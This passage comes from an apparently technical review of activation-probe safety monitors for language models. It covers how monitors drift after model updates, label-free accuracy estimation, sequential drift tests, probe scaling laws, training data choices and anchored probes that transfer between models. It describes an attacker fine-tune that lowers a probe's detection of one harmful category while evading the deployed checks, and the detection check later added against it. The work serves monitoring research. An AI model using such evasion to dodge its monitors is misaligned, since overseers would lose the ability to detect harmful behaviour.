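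Bakker and Louizos use a probe whose input is how a prompt's activations relate to those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. After an update, they run the anchors through the new model and keep the same probe, so they don't have to fit a new map each time. These probes kept more of their performance after updates than ordinary probes did. But after being transferred between separately trained models, they sometimes failed even when the new model's activations still encoded the monitored property.

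### Testing detection on held labelled cases

Checking the stored harmless prompts cannot detect a loss of detection that affects only harmful ones. Shire and Kim showed this by acting as an attacker who controls the update. They fine-tuned a Mistral model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts and otherwise stay close to a normal update. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs, lowering the category's TPR by at least 10 points without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

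Shire and Kim then added a check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts in each category. It caught every case in which a category had lost at least 10 points of TPR, both at the old threshold and after a reset. The operator can label these prompts before the update, so the check needs no new labels. But they designed it after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it. It also covers only the categories in the collection. Its estimates of the loss were rough, within a factor of 1.5 in five of nine cases.

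When the model changes, the old labels for a monitor that predicts its behavior may be out of date, so the operator has to run the new model and record what it does. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, which found that a probe for harmful prompts can keep its AUROC after the model is compressed, but this doesn't guarantee that the compressed model still refuses those prompts.

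### Choosing which monitors to check first

A company with hundreds of monitors may not be able to fully test all of them after each update. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before testing the updated model. This included the type of update, the probe's target, layer and original performance, and the distance between the two classes in the old activations.

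Duan compared the predictions with simple averages, such as the average loss for the same kind of update at the same layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means the predicted order is perfect.

| Kept out of training | Best simple average | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update at a time | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
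| One monitoring target | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two language models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The gain on an unseen language model was smaller than the 0.05 that Duan had required in advance. With only two models in the study, the predictor could learn little about how models differ. When only 30% of the cells could be tested, testing them in order of predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

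Duan recommends the predictor for "triage, not certification". It predicts losses of AUROC, which were a very poor sign of a misplaced threshold in Shire and Kim's tests. Rescoring 1,000 stored prompts takes little compute, so it makes sense to do it for every monitor and use the predictions to schedule the more demanding tests.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Before these studies of probes, researchers had tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from unlabelled cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of labelled old cases. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 82% of the new cases exceed that level, the classifier's estimated accuracy on them is 82%. On image and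 language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Shire and Kim adapted this method to a probe's threshold, and their version flagged 48% of the damaged cells. It ranked the cells by damage slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, so its low detection rate was partly due to where they set the cutoff for a flag.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy can miss a drop in the share of harmful requests a monitor catches. The earlier update that lowered every score by 1 halved the TPR, from 75% to 37%. If 1% of requests are harmful, the same update raises overall accuracy from 98.8% to 99.3%, because the monitor makes fewer mistakes on the harmless majority.

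Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used disagreement between classifiers instead of confidence. They compared many neural networks on old and new data. On many benchmarks, a network's new accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against its old accuracy, after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

How often two networks gave the same answer followed nearly the same line as accuracy, and measuring agreement needs no labels. An operator can therefore estimate the line's slope a and intercept b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy. On one set of new photographs, agreement gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205 on a probit scale. For a network with 90% accuracy on the old data, this predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new photographs, compared with 80.6% from the line fitted to true accuracies.

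Where the pattern held, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. The pattern didn't hold on some datasets, including tissue images from different hospitals, but on those datasets the agreement between networks didn't follow a line either, so a user would have had a warning.

The method transfers poorly to ordinary probes. Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, not for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later got it to work for linear classifiers on top of a pretrained image model, but only by starting their training from different random weights. When the classifiers differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they agreed too much on new data. On distorted images, the relative error of the accuracy estimates was 15% with random starting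 weights and 36–37% with varying the data order or selection. A regularised logistic regression like Shire and Kim's has a single best solution, so if training runs to completion, different starting weights produce the same probe and no useful disagreement.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds an outside reference by combining the classifier's predictions with those of a broadly trained model. Its estimates of the classifier's performance were generally better than those of earlier methods. The paper also notes that agreement between classifiers can rise under a shift even when their predictions are consistently wrong.

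### Identical scores with different labels

No unlabelled check can reveal every loss of detection, because the same scores can come with different labels. Suppose a fraud monitor scores 1,000 requests, and 100 of them ask how to regain access to an email account. With all else equal, the scores are the same whether those 100 requests come from the accounts' owners or from thieves who use the same words.

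| | Owners | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 82 |
| TPR | 80% | 41% |
| FPR | 2% | 2% |

Each request has the same text, activations and score in both cases. Any calculation that uses only these must give the same result, so it can't distinguish a TPR of 80% from one of 41%. Rescoring stored harmless prompts doesn't help, because the FPR is the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires labels for some of those 100 requests.

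Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, you can't calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions that determine how the new labels relate to the inputs. In one of their examples, the same new inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error depends on which shift occurred.

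Corrections to the scores have the same limit. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, another anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, studied probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It showed that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can produce calibrated probabilities after every possible update.

The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time at its old threshold and 87% at one chosen with labels from the benchmark. Two standard corrections could not replace those labels. Label-shift correction relies on the share of cases above the old threshold, and that share was what had gone wrong. Temperature scaling doesn't move any probability across a 50% threshold.

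### Tests that run continuously

An operator can watch for drift continuously when outcomes soon become known, as they often do for a monitor that predicts task failure. But repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and almost 100% after a year.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a test that limits the false alarm rate however long it runs. It raises an alarm when, with high confidence, the model's average error in use exceeds its earlier error by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. The test makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs true labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a version that doesn't need them, so it must assume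 something about how errors relate to the data available without labels.

In March 2026, Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, described a similar test for calibration, called PITMonitor. It works like a series of bets:

1. For each case, record where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. An outcome at the 90th percentile gives 0.9.
2. Rank this number among all the earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
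3. Divide the possible ranks into 100 equal bins and spread a stake over them before each case, putting more on bins that have come up often. The payoff is 100 times the share of the stake on the correct bin, so a bin with 2% of the stake doubles the money.
4. Raise an alarm when one unit of starting money has grown to 20.

If calibration is stable, no betting strategy makes money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 times its starting amount is at most 1/20. After a change, some bins come up more often than others and the money tends to grow. The time of a change isn't known in advance, so PITMonitor divides the starting money among bets that begin at different times.

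Farran ran 10,000 simulations of a regression model, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space. An older method, ADWIN, was faster and more accurate in all three tests, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases and false alarms in 0.9% of runs. However, ADWIN has no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length.

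PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, and it does not raise one for a monitor that was badly calibrated from the start and stays that way. It reacts more slowly after a long stable period because old cases dominate its bets. Restarting it after each model update would reduce this delay, but each restart adds up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

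## Choosing training data and monitor design

A monitor may need less repair after deployment if its developers first make good choices about how many examples to label, where to get them, and how the probe represents the model's activations.

### More labels and larger models

In October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured how probes improve with more labels and larger models. The study covered 20 base models from five families and trained probes on between 32 and a million labels. Its six datasets cover false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions.

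To stop probes from relying on vocabulary, each dataset consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a user asks for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound" notes in one example and passable "stage money" notes in the other. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Some vocabulary clues remained in the paired data. Claude wrote both the harmful and harmless requests, and the pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Later edits roughly halved that imbalance.

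The study defines probe error as E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error followed a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A·N^(−α).

For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.147 and α was 0.216. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216) = 0.86, so halving the error takes 1/0.216 = 4.6 doublings, or a model about 25 times as large. On the same task, doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 to 0.93 across the five model families. Within Qwen2.5, the factor ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 across the six tasks.

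With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

Without labels the probe guesses and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the last fraction shrinks to zero and the error approaches E(N). With the study's B of 3,427, the formula gives these errors for a model with 7.6 billion parameters:

| Labels | Probe error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 |
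| 1,000,000 | 0.095 |

The real probe for this model did slightly worse. It needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and never reached 0.10.

These figures are for a large probe that reads every layer and every token. A logistic regression on the last token did better with few labels, and its AUROC was 0.28 higher with 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model. The large probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones.

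The size law is useful for planning. When fitted on a family's smaller models, it predicted the error at the next size to within 25% of the measured value in 72% of cases. Assuming that the error would stay the same was that accurate in only 49% of cases.

But the study never trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another. The tests on false statements and sycophancy come closest, because they use kinds of facts absent from the training data. The jailbreak and planted-instruction tests use new requests, but with the same collection of templates as in training.

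The laws therefore don't establish how error falls, or whether it falls at all, on data of a different kind. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, more labels from the old data reduce only the error on that data. If a shift added a constant 0.10 to the probe's error, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels would cut the error on the new data from 0.24 to 0.20, but more labels of the same kind would never bring it below 0.19. The extra labels could even widen the gap between the errors on old and new data if the probe learned more of the old dataset's quirks from them.

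The fitted constants don't transfer reliably between models either. The laws for Qwen2.5's base models overestimated the error for its chat models in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

### Who wrote the examples

Training examples are on-policy if the monitored model wrote the responses itself. They are off-policy if people or another model wrote them, or if somebody edited the model's own text. When the model rarely misbehaves, off-policy examples of misbehavior are much easier to get than on-policy ones.

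Edited training examples can lack the signal a monitor needs. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. If a developer makes a malicious example by adding a threat to the end of a harmless response, the activations before the threat are identical to those for the harmless response. If the model had generated the threat itself, its earlier activations might already have indicated that a threat was coming. A probe trained on the edited example can't learn that earlier signal, and may instead learn to detect words that the model wouldn't have generated.

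The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* describes a way to check for this problem. It trains a logistic regression probe on a model's own harmless responses and on responses with "I HATE YOU" added by hand, then tests it on responses in which the model produced that phrase itself. It then replaces some of the edited training examples with genuine ones. If a few replacements improve the probe a lot, the edited examples were a poor substitute for genuine ones.

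Who wrote the training text should matter less when the label describes the text rather than the model's conduct. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4o wrote all the probes' original training data. When asked only for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words, so the researchers asked it for varied situations first and then for messages in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could classify too easily.

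The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, five of them collected from real sources such as medical notes. This is good evidence that training on synthetic text can work across topics and styles. But the test was easier than live traffic, because GPT-4o also labelled the test data and the researchers dropped every case it rated ambiguous. Even on this easier test, the best probe missed over half of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

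Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved AUROC significantly. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B itself prompted to act as a monitor. The synthetic data still helped with 256 target examples.

Some errors still came from single words. The probe labeled a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed "emergency". It also failed on prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

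Off-policy training data seems riskier when the label depends on what the model is doing, such as whether it is lying. In the preference-learning tests described earlier, a lie detector raised fewer false alarms when trained on the model's own responses than on other models' text.

On-policy data isn't always better. *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, another LessWrong post, describes training a model to confess that an answer attributed to it was wrong. The answer was either the model's own mistake or a wrong answer it never gave, and training on the second kind generalized better. This is possibly because a model often believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to report what it knows. The experiment concerns a model's statements about itself, so it's only indirect evidence about probes.

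### A handful of positive examples

A team that insists on genuine misbehavior for its positive examples may have three of them and thousands of harmless examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the extra harmless examples help by comparing training on all of them with training on equal numbers of positive and harmless examples.

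They trained some probes to detect spam emails, using 1,750 legitimate emails as harmless examples, and others to detect dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark, using 340 honest answers. They also tested the email probes on text messages, which were not in the training data. The table shows how much the extra harmless examples changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

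| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra examples helped most when positives were very scarce. But on text messages, the only test with a distribution shift, the true positive rate fell. The probes may have learned too much about what legitimate emails look like.

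Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam examples based on the real ones. Making twice as many raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they started to learn the generator's style.

"Reliable" is a strong word for these results, because spam is an easy concept for a modern model and the experiment used only emails that the model itself classified correctly. A team with so few positives also has trouble checking its monitor. If it holds out ten positives for testing and the monitor catches all ten, the TPR could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it holds out three and the monitor catches all three, the TPR could be as low as 37%. The shortage of positives doesn't affect the certified limit on false alarms, which requires only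 harmless cases.

### Probes that can move between models

Labels are also expensive because an ordinary probe works only with the model it was trained on. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed describing an activation by its similarity to those of the anchors, the fixed reference examples mentioned earlier. For anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of x is

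r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)), where cos(x, a) = x·a / (|x||a|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. An example with two anchors and two-number activations shows which changes don't affect it. The middle column rotates every activation by 90°, and the last column adds 1 to the first number of each activation.

| | Original | Rotated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
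| Second anchor | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| New prompt | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Cosine with first anchor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Cosine with second anchor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If an ordinary probe reads the first number of the prompt's activation, the rotation changes its reading from 0.6 to −0.8. The two cosines stay the same because the rotation turns the prompt and the anchors together, which preserves the angles between them. Reflections and changes of scale also preserve these angles. Adding a constant to all activations does not preserve them, and model updates can have a similar effect by moving all activations in roughly the same direction.

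Bakker and Louizos applied the idea to monitors in October 2026, using the angles themselves as the probe's inputs. They joined the activations from all layers into one long list, then measured its angle to each of 300 or 600 anchors. Every model therefore produces the same number of inputs for the probe, whatever its size. To move the probe to a new model, a team runs the anchors through that model, without any labels.

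The table gives AUROC averaged over target models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models, so they used no labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two MMLU answers is right | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
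| Which of two TruthfulQA answers is right | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response to a BeaverTails prompt | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response to a Toxic-chat prompt | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The MMLU result is impressive but the easiest to explain, since the right answer is the same for every model. The maths result is more surprising because the probe read only the first 128 tokens of another model's solution and still predicted success as well as an ordinary probe trained on that model. It may have done this partly by detecting which problems were hard.

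Anchored probes also performed better on some new datasets. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one collection of maths problems and tested them on an easier one, using the same model. Anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes. For unsafe responses, the two kinds performed about equally.

Several transfers failed:

- On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well.
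- On maths problems, transfer to GPT-OSS-20B gave an AUROC of 0.524, against 0.787 for a probe trained on it.
- On BeaverTails, AUROC was 0.630 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B. These estimates are very noisy because the newer models rarely gave unsafe responses.
- A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked on the 70-billion-parameter one, with an AUROC of 0.948, but transfer in the other direction was near chance.

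A team without labels from the new model would not see such a failure coming.

AUROC also understates the losses at a strict threshold. In one test, probes predicted which answer a model would choose when asked whether a stored response was safe. When the probes were moved to another model, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the TPR at a 10% FPR fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. The 76.0% TPR requires a threshold that gives a 10% FPR on the new model, so a team would have to reset the threshold after the move.

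When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned their two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, anchored probes lost only 0.001 to 0.042 of AUROC, while ordinary probes lost roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The anchored probes may have done better because they combined six layers, while each ordinary probe read one. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes. Rotation is probably not the reason, because the anchored probes kept the anchors' old activations, and running the anchors through the fine-tuned model often made the results worse.

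### Costs and benefits

For a new topic or product, a few dozen labelled examples from the new setting seem more useful than thousands more from the old one. McKenzie and colleagues measured a gain from 32 such examples, but nobody has shown that the scaling laws hold across datasets. Design choices can help with narrower problems. Varied styles made deception probes more robust to new wording, rolling windows helped with long prompts, and cascades pass uncertain cases to a stronger monitor.

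| Choice | Main cost | Shift it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Labelling, with little gain beyond about 100,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model | None shown |
| A larger monitored model | More compute for every request | None shown, though error on familiar data falls |
| Synthetic examples | Generating text and filtering out telltale words | New topics and styles, if the label describes the text |
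| The model's own responses | Finding and labelling rare misbehavior | From other authors' text to the model's own conduct |
| A few dozen examples from deployment | Labelling them again for each new setting | New topics and kinds of user |
| Many harmless examples with few positives | Very little | None shown, and the TPR fell on text messages |
| Anchors | Running the anchors through each new model and reading all its layers | New models and some new datasets |
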